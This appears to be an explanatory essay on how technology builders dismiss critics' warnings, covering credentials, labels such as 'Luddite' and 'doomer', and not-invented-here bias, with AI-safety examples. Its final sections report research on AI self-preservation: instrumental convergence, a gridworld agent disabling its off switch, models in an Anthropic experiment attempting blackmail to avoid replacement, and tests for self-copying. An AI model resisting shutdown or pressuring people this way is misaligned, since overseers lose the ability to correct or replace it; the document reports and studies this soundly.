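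Ballantyne's argument leaves room for critics to speak. He objects to confident opinions on questions outside a person's competence, but he accepts that people may investigate those questions. He also regards a conditional claim as part of an expert's own field. A fire investigator who has never opened a battery can properly say that if the cells give off the gas named in the company's data sheet, a closed shed is a dangerous place to keep them. If the engineer knows that the cells no longer give off that gas, he can rebut her warning by saying so.

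In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that a trespasser, someone who judges matters outside her own field, has the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that she also needs to judge well when and to whom to defer. This suggests that it is fairer to ask whether a critic knows what specialists have already said about her worry, and has an answer to it, than to ask whether she has ever built the product.

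### Rachel Carson's qualifications

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) argued that DDT and other synthetic pesticides were killing birds and fish, building up in the food chain and perhaps harming people. Carson had a master's degree in zoology and had worked for the US government's fisheries and wildlife agencies for about sixteen years. She had no doctorate and no university post, and most readers knew her for her books about the sea.

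Opponents of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* attacked her qualifications. William Darby, a nutrition scientist at Vanderbilt University, reviewed the book for a chemists' trade magazine under the headline "Silence, Miss Carson". He concluded that people should ignore it, given how her qualifications compared with those of the country's scientific leaders. Robert White-Stevens, a biochemist at the pesticide maker American Cyanamid, became the industry's most visible spokesman against her. He called her a fanatic about the balance of nature, but he also made two claims that people could check, that she had her facts wrong and that insects and disease would return if farmers gave up pesticides.

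Judging whether DDT kills robins requires knowledge of birds rather than of how to make DDT. Carson drew on people such as George Wallace, an ornithologist at Michigan State University who had found robins dying on campus after crews sprayed the elm trees. On that subject, White-Stevens was the one speaking outside his field. Carson was not a toxicologist either, and her case was weaker on human cancer, where it was reasonable to want a specialist's opinion. But she had printed some fifty pages of sources, so readers who doubted her competence could check her evidence themselves.

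President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee reported on pesticides in May 1963. It agreed with the industry that the country needed them to grow food and control disease. (Carson had not asked for a complete ban.) But it also said that scientists knew too little about their long-term effects, and it recommended that the country aim to stop using persistent toxic pesticides. It credited *Silent Spring* with making the public aware that pesticides could be poisonous.

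The committee did not go through the book claim by claim, so its report doesn't show that Carson was right about everything. Darby's advice would have been bad even if the committee had sided with the manufacturers, because he told readers to ignore a book whose sources they could look up. Pauling was wrong about vitamin C despite his two Nobel prizes, and Carson, who had a master's degree, was largely right about DDT. These two cases are enough to show that credentials don't settle whether a claim is right, though not how often credentials mislead.

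### What AI experts know about the warnings

People on each side of the argument about AI suspect that the other side doesn't know the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for evidence of this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) He asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning what they thought about the risks and how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

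Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which counts against the claim that only outsiders worry. However, 43% thought that people generally overstate these risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth some concern.

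The survey is weak evidence about builders. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most respondents were academics, and only 18 worked in industry. People with strong views on AI safety may have been either more or less likely to answer. The answers also date from before 2025. At the time of the survey, only 27% of respondents thought that existing methods could produce an AI better at science than the best human scientists, and some have probably changed their minds since.

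One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because those subgoals help with almost any goal. The idea is central to many warnings about losing control of AI, but 63% of respondents had either never heard of it or only heard of it. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

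People who were least familiar with the safety terms tended to be the least worried. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. But the overall pattern is weak. The strongest correlation between knowing a safety term and holding one of the main beliefs about risk was −0.30, which would account for about 9% of the variation in people's answers. Knowing the terms was almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

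Safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too. They knew some machine-learning concepts less well than their colleagues did, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. But 44% of the academics had also at most heard of these, so knowing the term is a poor test of who is fit to discuss AI, even though a builder could take the safety researchers' gaps as proof that they don't understand the machines.

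Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. That may be so, but we would see the same correlation between knowing the terms and being worried if people who were already worried read about the subject and those who found it far-fetched didn't. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They know the terms from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. A few such people could account for a good part of a weak correlation.

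Field also gave each person one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect, although a short text can teach only a little and only 87 people reached this stage.

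Even if learning about AI safety made people worry, that wouldn't show that their worry was justified. People who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are presumably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. People who know a lot about epidemics may also worry about them more than others, with good reason. A survey would show much the same correlation in both cases. To find out which case AI resembles, somebody has to examine whether systems with different goals tend to resist being switched off.

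## Calling critics doomers, Luddites and alarmists

A builder can also avoid examining a warning by labeling the critic. Suppose the battery engineer mentions the letter at a meeting and says it comes from "one of those battery Luddites". Everyone laughs and moves on to packaging. He has only told his colleagues what kind of person she is, whereas with the standing objection he would have questioned her training.

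A colleague who hears the campaigner called a "Luddite" thinks of everyone who has ever complained about batteries, including the man who believes they give off harmful rays. If most of those complaints were silly, hers looks silly too, even though she wrote specifically about one pack, one kind of weather and eleven tests.

Calling her a Luddite also replaces her claim with one that is easier to rebut. She says this pack can catch fire if it charges in the cold. Luddites, as most people now use the word, think new machines are bad. The engineer can reply that batteries have cut thousands of families' electricity bills, which may well be true, but nobody at the meeting learns whether the pack is safe to charge in January.

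The joke also makes it harder to agree with her openly. A junior colleague who had been thinking of putting a pack in the cold chamber would first have to side with someone who has been called a Luddite. He may keep quiet even if the joke did not change his opinion of the letter.

An argument can also embarrass a critic, but people can check it. If an engineer says that a campaigner tested damaged cells, the claim hurts her only if she did. A label such as "alarmist" is sometimes shorthand for such an argument. If the engineer means that the campaigner has a long record of false alarms, he should say so.

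"Alarmist" means someone who raises alarms without good reason. Anyone who calls a critic an alarmist is already claiming that the alarm is false, so the label can't also be a reason to believe that claim.

### Describing and dismissing

A rough test of whether a label describes a critic or dismisses her is whether she would accept it. The campaigner would probably accept "opponent of home batteries" and reject "Luddite". Her answer doesn't settle whether the label is accurate, since few swindlers would call themselves swindlers. But if she rejects it, the engineer should ask what it adds to a plain statement of her views.

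An insider can check whether a label gives him a reason to dismiss a warning by replacing it with a plain description of the critic's view. "We needn't worry about the letter, because it comes from a Luddite" sounds like a reason, but it stops sounding like one when "a Luddite" is replaced with "someone who thinks home batteries are dangerous."

### The Luddites of 1811 to 1816

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines over more specific complaints than their name now suggests. They signed their letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The attacks began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose trade had used knitting frames for some two centuries. The knitters objected that employers were cutting pay, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and using wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart.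 They often spared the frames of employers who paid the accepted rates.

Machine-breaking soon spread to Lancashire, where the targets included power looms, and to Yorkshire, where men called croppers finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. The croppers smashed shearing frames, which let a few people do the work of many. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and courts hanged some of the machine-breakers. The last big attacks came in 1816.

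Eric Hobsbawm, in his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, so workers put pressure on an employer by threatening his property, and many had no special hostility to machines. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), stressed that Parliament had been scrapping old laws that protected skilled trades. He saw the Luddites as defending those protections against employers who wanted to be free of them. He also thought some Luddites hoped for a revolution, which other historians have doubted.

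Fortune (2023) likewise describes the Luddites as skilled users of the technology of their time who opposed the industrialists taking away their way of life. This description fits the knitters better than the croppers, who did want to get rid of a particular machine, the shearing frame. The croppers said it would destroy their trade, and within a few decades it mostly had. Many people think cheaper cloth was worth it, and they can still accept that the croppers' prediction was correct.

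The modern meaning of "Luddite" has little to do with the original knitters, who operated machines for a living. In 1959 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution. Fortune notes that people now call themselves Luddites when they can't work out how to send an emoji. A builder who calls a critic a Luddite suggests that she is afraid of machines or bad with them.

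### An award for warning about AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used to give an annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) said the award was meant to expose how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" holds back progress. The public voted on ten nominees for the 2015 award, and "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, won with 27% of the vote.

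The other nominees included states that banned red-light cameras, campaigners against autonomous weapons, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels. The case against one of these might be excellent and the case against another hopeless. The ten have in common only that ITIF thought they were slowing something down.

In ITIF's announcement (2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, said that of course neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and added that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. So the award described them inaccurately, by ITIF's own admission. Atkinson complained that frightening talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and so reduces support for AI research. That may be a good reason to choose one's words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is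 real. Apart from calling the scenarios "sci-fi", the announcement gave no reason to think it wasn't.

ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* objected that not all innovation is good. It also noted that the main award for 2014 had gone to states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Musk, who ran Tesla, was himself labelled a Luddite within a year.

### How "doomer" reached AI

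The word "doomer" is much newer. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil used it for those who expected civilisation to collapse once oil production began to fall. Around 2018 it became the name of a cartoon meme character, a gloomy young man with a cigarette who has given up on the future. By early 2023, people who discussed the dangers of AI were calling one another doomers.

By 2023, being a "doomer" could be a matter of degree. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from people who all take the risk seriously. The estimates range from 2%, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject.

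"Doomer" has never had an agreed meaning. *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a few people at a party defined it differently. Some applied it to anyone who put the chance of catastrophe at about 80% or more, others included people who put it at 5% but thought it was a serious problem, and others meant only a small circle of researchers around Yudkowsky. A builder who replies to "the doomers" doesn't have to say which group he means, so his argument may address people who think AI will probably kill us without addressing those who think it will probably turn out fine but take a 5% risk seriously.

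The same post argues that the label turns a belief into an identity. "Given the evidence I have, I think this is likely" becomes a fact about what sort of person someone is, and people find it harder to change their minds about that. The post offers no measurements and leaves open whether people should stop using the word. The worry applies to builders too, since anyone known as a "non-doomer" will also find it awkward to change sides.

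### From Andreessen to Sacks

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. It claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder. It also claims that there has been a long campaign against technology and life, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The manifesto says that its enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

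The claim about lives is a proper argument. If AI would cure diseases, people would die because of a delay, and anyone proposing a pause should take those deaths into account. The list, however, puts a biologist who fears that a chatbot could help someone make a virus in the same movement as a company that publishes a sustainability report, and it contains no argument against the views of either.

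David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, brought the word "doomer" into government. He counts as an insider because he promoted the technology as an official. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) sets out his reasons in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. Sacks argued that no leading model was far ahead of the others, and that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered most of the capability for much less money. He also expected specialised products to share the work with general ones, and said that AI systems still needed people to set their goals and check their output.

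Besides calling names, Sacks made claims here that can each be checked. They are evidence against one scenario, in which a single system rapidly improves itself and leaves its competitors behind, but much weaker evidence against other warnings. Vigorous competition among five companies would not reassure a critic who fears that rivals will cut corners on safety, and a critic who fears misuse might worry more about powerful models that anyone can download. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also quotes Sacks as writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His account of AI in August 2025 could not show that warnings about later systems were wrong.

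Some of the people Sacks had in mind said he had answered the wrong claim. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Several of the others now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before, but still expected them. Sacks could fairly criticize anyone who had confidently predicted a runaway system by 2025, but he would have made a better case by naming and quoting them.

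By September 2026, some of the loudest warnings came from the people building AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's science council, told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic". According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he also said that the risks could be managed, and that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside for people who could. He labeled the fear a panic, but he also took a position that is fairly demanding for the companies.

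The same month, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called belief in an AI apocalypse a "religion" and a "doomsday cult" that had taken over the AI laboratories. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports his remarks with approval. His best point is that the prophecies date from the early 2000s, before today's systems existed, which suggests some people would be making them whatever engineers had built. But others, such as Geoffrey Hinton, became worried after seeing what recent systems could do. The age of the early arguments also doesn't show that they were bad.

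### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that public distrust of AI was not a natural reaction. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said rich donors had paid for with "propaganda money". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figures behind this claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Weiss-Blatt counted hundreds of organisations that promote strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development, and more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Most of the donors belonged to the movement, and by far the largest funder was Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy.

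Open Philanthropy didn't deny paying for such work. It said AI had enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan efforts to manage them. So a few rich people have clearly put a lot of money into this cause, although the total comes from Weiss-Blatt, not an independent audit.

However, the total covers money to study or reduce the risk as well as money to talk about it, so it isn't a measure of propaganda. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants went to technical research at AI companies. Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down", while Roytburg notes that its members use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate.

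Sacks argued that the money had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz spends in each. A better test would be whether Americans became more worried about AI after the grants began, especially about the dangers the donors care about. A defender of effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. If so, the grants may have had little effect on public opinion.

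Even if every dollar had gone on advertising, the advertisements could still be true. (Whether money gives a reason to doubt the person warning is a separate question, which belongs with the motive charge.)

### People who use the word themselves

Some critics accept the name "doomer". In Liron Shapira's *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, the journalist Robert Wright introduces Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, as a doomer "in the non-pejorative sense". Wright adds that people worried about AI disagree about whether to embrace the word. Many prefer to call themselves advocates of AI safety.

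People who call others doomers sometimes reply that they have no better short name. "AI safety" also covers work on bias and on making products reliable, which plenty of builders support. Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", but it hasn't caught on. "AI pessimist" is more neutral, but it doesn't suit someone who thinks that AI is very dangerous and that governments will probably agree to control it. A newspaper can't list a person's probabilities every time it mentions them, so some shorthand is reasonable. Using a label in a headline does less harm than using it instead of answering a critic's argument.

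Critics label builders too. Some enthusiasts chose the name "accelerationist" for themselves, but, as with "doomer", other people also apply it. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, uses it for the president's policy, and others use it to suggest recklessness. "Shill" is worse because it accuses someone of saying what he is paid to say, and hardly anybody accepts the label. A critic who calls an engineer a shill has not shown that his battery is unsafe. If he had sent her eleven clean test results, she would have owed them the same attention that he owed hers.

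### Do labels change what people believe?

There appears to be no published experiment on how the word "doomer" affects people's response to a warning. The closest research is on the phrase "conspiracy theory", which many scholars thought could discredit a claim regardless of the evidence for it.

Wood, in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected people to believe a claim less when it was called a conspiracy theory, but two experiments found no clear effect. In the first, he asked 150 Americans to rate how likely various claims were on a scale from 1 to 5, calling the claims either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". Speculative claims scored 2.46 under both names. Claims about real conspiracies scored 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that could easily be chance. People may have already made up their minds about these claims, so Wood invented a Canadian political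 scandal and showed 802 people a news story about it, with a headline that mentioned either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". Belief averaged 4.81 out of 7 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second, which was also not a clear difference. The second experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small effect.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 people and also found no convincing effect of the label on belief. They then tested the reverse. The less people believed a statement, the more they wanted to call it a conspiracy theory, and when the researchers made some statements less believable, people preferred the label for those. If "Luddite" works like this, an engineer calls a campaigner a Luddite because he has already decided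 the campaigner is wrong. Persuading him to stop using the word would make him more polite, but he still might not read the campaigner's warning.

A label may have more effect if it is scornful. In a later survey experiment, 1,000 American adults rated a statement about the murder of President Kennedy. When the statement said only that others besides Lee Harvey Oswald were involved, 48% strongly supported that view. When it dismissed the view as an unjustified belief and "just another conspiracy theory", 30% did. Some of that gap would have appeared without the label, because supporters of the theory had to agree with the first version but disagree with the second, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

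Labels could also silence people without persuading them. Douglas and colleagues describe experiments by Lantian and others in which people who wrote in support of conspiracy theories about the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting were more afraid of social exclusion than people who wrote against them. Both groups saw the phrase "conspiracy theory", so the fear may have come from the belief rather than the label. Still, someone who fears exclusion may keep quiet about a claim they privately find plausible.

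Most of the people in these experiments answered anonymously and had no colleagues to impress, unlike the junior engineer at the meeting. An experiment on the word "doomer" could give engineers the same warning, attributed to either "a critic" or "a doomer", and ask whether they believe it. It should also ask whether they would bring it up in front of their boss.

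## Not-invented-here: rejecting ideas because of where they came from

Suppose the battery engineer gets a second letter, this time from a respected laboratory in another country, describing a cheap vent that keeps cells from overheating. He may still put it in the folder because his team designs its own vents. He has no grudge against the laboratory and doesn't doubt its training, so neither a label nor the standing objection would help him dismiss the letter.

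Not-invented-here syndrome is engineers' name for a bias against ideas based on where they came from. In *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, Antons and Piller (2015) apply the term to knowledge from another field, organisation or place. The bias does harm when it makes someone reject or neglect knowledge that would have helped.

*Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) summarises five functions that Antons and Piller identified for such an attitude. The *ego-defensive* function protects a person's opinion of himself. If the foreign laboratory took a month to solve a problem that had beaten the engineer for two years, he would feel better if its vent were no good. The *social-adjustive* function similarly protects a group, such as the combustion-engine designers at a carmaker that is starting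 to build electric cars. The *value-expressive* function lets people stand up for what they believe in, as when an environmentalist rejects an idea that relies on toxic materials. The *knowledge* function keeps a person's beliefs consistent, because he takes in only what agrees with them. The *utilitarian* function concerns rewards, including the pleasure of being able to say "I had this brilliant idea".

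These call for different remedies. If a company pays its engineers a bonus for each patent they file and nothing for a good idea they borrow, it should change the bonus before training them to be more open-minded. And the environmentalist may be right about the toxic materials.

### Sound reasons to refuse

An engineer can have unbiased reasons to reject the vent. It may not fit the casing, or it may cost more to adapt than to design a new one. The laboratory may own a patent, or may have tested only three vents. Hannen and colleagues list similar reasons: the cost of absorbing an idea, intellectual property, incompatible technology and the risk of using something unproven.

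To an observer, a sound rejection of an outside idea can look the same as a biased one. Hannen and colleagues open with the example of the VDMA, a German engineering association with more than 3,100 member companies. It published six technical problems that its members had not solved and received nearly 20 proposals for each. Many were feasible, according to the researchers, but the members' developers adopted none of them and insisted on working out their own solutions. The association eventually shelved the scheme.

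"Feasible" is a low bar, and a company needs only one solution to each problem, so it would have rejected most of the proposals even without bias. Adopting none out of more than a hundred does look suspicious, but to show bias, one would have to know what the developers built instead and whether it was any better.

### What the studies measured

The best-known study is Katz and Allen's *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), published in a journal as *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982). They studied 50 project teams drawn from 345 professionals at one American company's research site. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, everyone reported whom they had talked to about work. Nine managers rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale.

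Teams whose members had averaged less than one and a half years on the project scored 4.29. Those averaging between one and a half and five years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and those averaging five years or more scored 4.07. None of the ten longest-standing teams was among the site's better performers. The members' ages did not explain the decline. Among the 30 teams with an average of at least two and a half years together, the longer a team had been together, the less its members tended to talk to professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32).

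Katz and Allen concluded that long-standing teams cut themselves off from outside technology. This is plausible, but they never measured anyone's attitude to outside ideas or recorded a team rejecting one. Long-standing teams also talked less among themselves, which the researchers had not expected and which suggests boredom more than arrogance. When they looked at different kinds of project separately, contact with outside professionals explained little of the decline in performance. Among the 12 development projects it explained none, while contact with the company's own divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing, explained about half of the link between a team's age and its performance. The study is good evidence that teams' performance declines over time, but much weaker evidence that disdain for outsiders is the cause.

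Later researchers tried to measure the attitude itself. Because people may not admit to it, or even know they have it, Antons, Declerck and colleagues developed an implicit measure as well as an explicit one, using four studies with 1,238 people (*Assessing the not‐invented‐here syndrome*, 2017). In implicit tests, researchers infer what people think from how quickly they sort words, instead of asking them.

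Hannen and colleagues collected usable questionnaire answers about 565 research and development projects that involved an outside partner. Respondents rated the partner's information on six pairs of words, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant" or "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The worse they rated it, the less of it they used (a correlation of −0.37) and the less successful they thought the project was (−0.28). The link with use was weaker among people who said they had tried to see things from the partner's point of view.

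Some partners do supply bad information. A respondent who calls it untrustworthy may be prejudiced, or may have caught the partner making things up, and both would get the same score on the questionnaire. About a tenth of the projects scored clearly on the negative side, but some of those respondents were probably right about their partners. On the other hand, the researchers found their respondents among people who had sent solutions to other companies' problems through an open innovation service, so the sample may have been unusually friendly to outside ideas.

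Hussinger and Wastyn (*In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, 2011) asked whether resistance to outside knowledge depends on who it comes from. They used a 2003 survey of 905 German manufacturers, 90 of which said that internal resistance had delayed, cancelled or prevented an innovation project. Firms that used outside knowledge were not clearly more likely to report resistance, but firms that used competitors' knowledge were 35% more likely to report it. Since only about one firm in ten reported any resistance, this probably means a rise of a few percentage points. They found no such effect for knowledge from universities, suppliers or customers.

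Their explanation comes from *social identity theory*, which holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. Employees of a battery company can accept that a university knows more chemistry, because they don't measure their company against universities. Admitting that a rival makes a better battery would hurt their pride more. The theory also predicts more resistance in successful firms, whose employees have more to be proud of. Consistent with this, the effect of competitors' knowledge appeared only among the most profitable third of firms.

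The survey didn't record which projects met resistance or which ones used a competitor's ideas, so the resistance may have had nothing to do with those ideas. Only 121 of the firms had used knowledge from universities and other scientific institutions, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

An experiment gives better evidence that origin itself matters. *What do we have in-common?* (Weissenberger-Eibl and Hampel, 2021) tested 1,097 employees of a multinational company. Those who identified more with their organisation, and those of higher status, showed more of the bias. A short exercise that led people to see themselves and the outsiders as members of one larger group removed the bias completely. If employees had marked ideas down only because the ideas were bad, seeing the source differently shouldn't have changed their ratings. But *Externe Wissensintegration und das Not-Invented-Here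 Syndrom* (Hampel, 2021), a dissertation that seems to cover the same experiment, measured the bias through employees' ratings of innovation ideas, and it is easier to rate an idea highly than to give up one's own design for it.

### When outsiders get a better hearing than colleagues

Managers sometimes have the opposite bias. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) follows Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad buffets, before and after it bought a smaller rival called Zoopa. While the two were competitors, Fresh Choice admired Zoopa's restaurants and tried out roast chicken and pizza, as Zoopa had done. After the purchase, Fresh Choice could question Zoopa's managers freely, but it lost interest in what they knew. The managers left, partly out of frustration.

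From 1995, scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto worked on a web service for printing, summarising and translating documents, but got little support from the rest of the company. When an outside firm, Impresse, began to offer something similar, Xerox sent people to look at it as a possible partner or even a purchase.

Menon and Pfeffer give two explanations. One is that colleagues compete for the same promotions, so praising a colleague's idea helps a rival, whereas learning from another company looks enterprising. Menon and Pfeffer asked 110 business students to imagine two hotel managers with equally good results, one who had copied a service from another hotel in the chain and one who had copied a competitor. The students gave the first manager an average bonus of $42 and the second $57. The other explanation is that people see their colleagues' mistakes up close. For example,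 once Fresh Choice owned Zoopa, it discovered how much food Zoopa threw away.

Zoopa did waste food, though, so Fresh Choice may have overrated it before the purchase and judged it more fairly afterwards. Two companies also can't show how common the pattern is. But Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, found the same pattern in three further studies. The more a rival threatened people, the more they avoided its knowledge if the rival was inside their organisation, and the more they pursued it if the rival was outside.

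This seems to contradict the German survey, in which competitors' knowledge was the only kind associated with resistance. Both findings may be right if managers like the ideas they bring back from a competitor's restaurant but the staff who have to carry them out do not. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the two groups. Either way, people's reactions to outside ideas depend on who the outsider is and on what they themselves stand to gain or lose by agreeing.

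### From useful ideas to warnings

All of these studies concern knowledge that was supposed to help. If the engineer ignores the foreign laboratory's vent, he loses only a possible improvement to his next battery. The campaigner's letter is about a pack he has already designed and sold. If she is right, he made a mistake, his colleagues missed it, and the company may have to pay for a recall. Most of the five functions therefore give him more reason to reject her letter than the laboratory's vent.

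The preference for outsiders probably doesn't extend to warnings either. The business students rewarded a manager for bringing back a competitor's good idea, but a company seems unlikely to reward an engineer who returns from a conference with a reason to stop selling its batteries.

In one respect, a warning should be easier for an engineer to accept than an outsider's design. Using the design means admitting that someone else came up with it, but to act on a warning he only has to accept that there is a problem, which he can then solve himself and take the credit for.

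He might also have ignored the same warning from his own safety department. If so, he rejected it because it was bad news, not because it came from outside. None of the studies above can separate these explanations, because none of them used bad news. An experiment could separate them by giving engineers either a useful idea or a warning, and attributing it to either a colleague or a stranger. Not-invented-here would explain the rejection of outside warnings only to the extent that engineers treated the stranger's warning worse than the colleague's.

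### Instrumental goals reach the AI laboratories

Several ideas about the dangers of AI began outside the companies that now build it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, an early argument for instrumental convergence, an idea most of the researchers in Field's survey barely knew. He expected advanced AI systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals unless their designers took care to prevent this. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

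In 2016 six researchers, three at Google, one at OpenAI and two at universities, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described five kinds of accident that could happen with ordinary machine learning, all of which other researchers could study in experiments. Its main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its designers hadn't made protecting vases part of its goal, or switch off its own camera because they rewarded it for seeing no mess.

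If builders neglected the outsiders' argument between 2008 and 2016, there are at least three possible reasons: where it came from, the lack of anything to test, or what they would have had to give up to act on it.

Part of the delay is only apparent. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI at the end of 2015, so neither could have ignored Omohundro in 2008. Some of their founders also took such arguments seriously from the start. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already written about superintelligent machines, and Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog several months before he co-founded OpenAI. The founders of AI companies may not be typical of people in machine learning, many of whom found the subject far-fetched.

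*Concrete Problems* also explained why it discussed cleaning robots instead of superintelligence. It cited Bostrom's book and credited outside institutes that had worked on related questions, but said that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. This objection is to the form of the argument, and it is reasonable because nobody in 2016 could run an experiment on a superintelligent system.

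The choice of a cleaning robot may also have been tactful. Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 research and development staff, 5 of whom described controlling what they told colleagues about outside partners. One said that when the source of a promising idea was likely to cause trouble, the team held back some details until later. *Concrete Problems* did not hide its sources, but an example of a robot knocking over a vase was probably easier to show to a sceptical colleague than one about the end of the world.

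It also left out much of the original argument, since none of its five problems is about a system that protects itself or acquires resources. The same year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took up part of that argument in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which worked out mathematically how people could interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. A company researcher and an outsider were therefore writing about the off switch together within two years of Bostrom's book. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of very simple computer games. In one, a program can reach its goal more reliably by first pressing a button that disables its off switch.

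By 2025 developers could test the idea on systems that people used. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models from several companies, including its own, control of an email account at an invented firm. Many of them tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. The situation was contrived and left the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use. But the experiment tested a claim very like Omohundro's, and Anthropic would have preferred a different result.

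The lack of a testable form seems to explain most of the delay, but the 2017 games were so simple that someone could have written them in 2008, when researchers already had programs that learned from rewards. The argument lacked an experiment partly because hardly anyone had tried to design one. A builder who says "come back when you have data" may be asking outsiders to do work that he could do more easily himself.

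Cost doesn't explain the delay well, since a paper about cleaning robots costs a large company almost nothing. But cost helps explain which of the outsiders' ideas the companies adopted, because they took up the research topics years before they accepted anything that might hold up a product. If they had been rejecting ideas out of dislike for outsiders, they should have rejected the inexpensive ones too.

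### Letting outsiders test the models

Outside evaluation is a better case for studying cost and origin, because outsiders can clearly test a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, the same behaviour that had worried Omohundro. The Center could not train the model further for these tests, and it did not test the final version. Its evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR.

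In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. American and British government institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them in late 2024. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it was also letting METR read the model's written reasoning.

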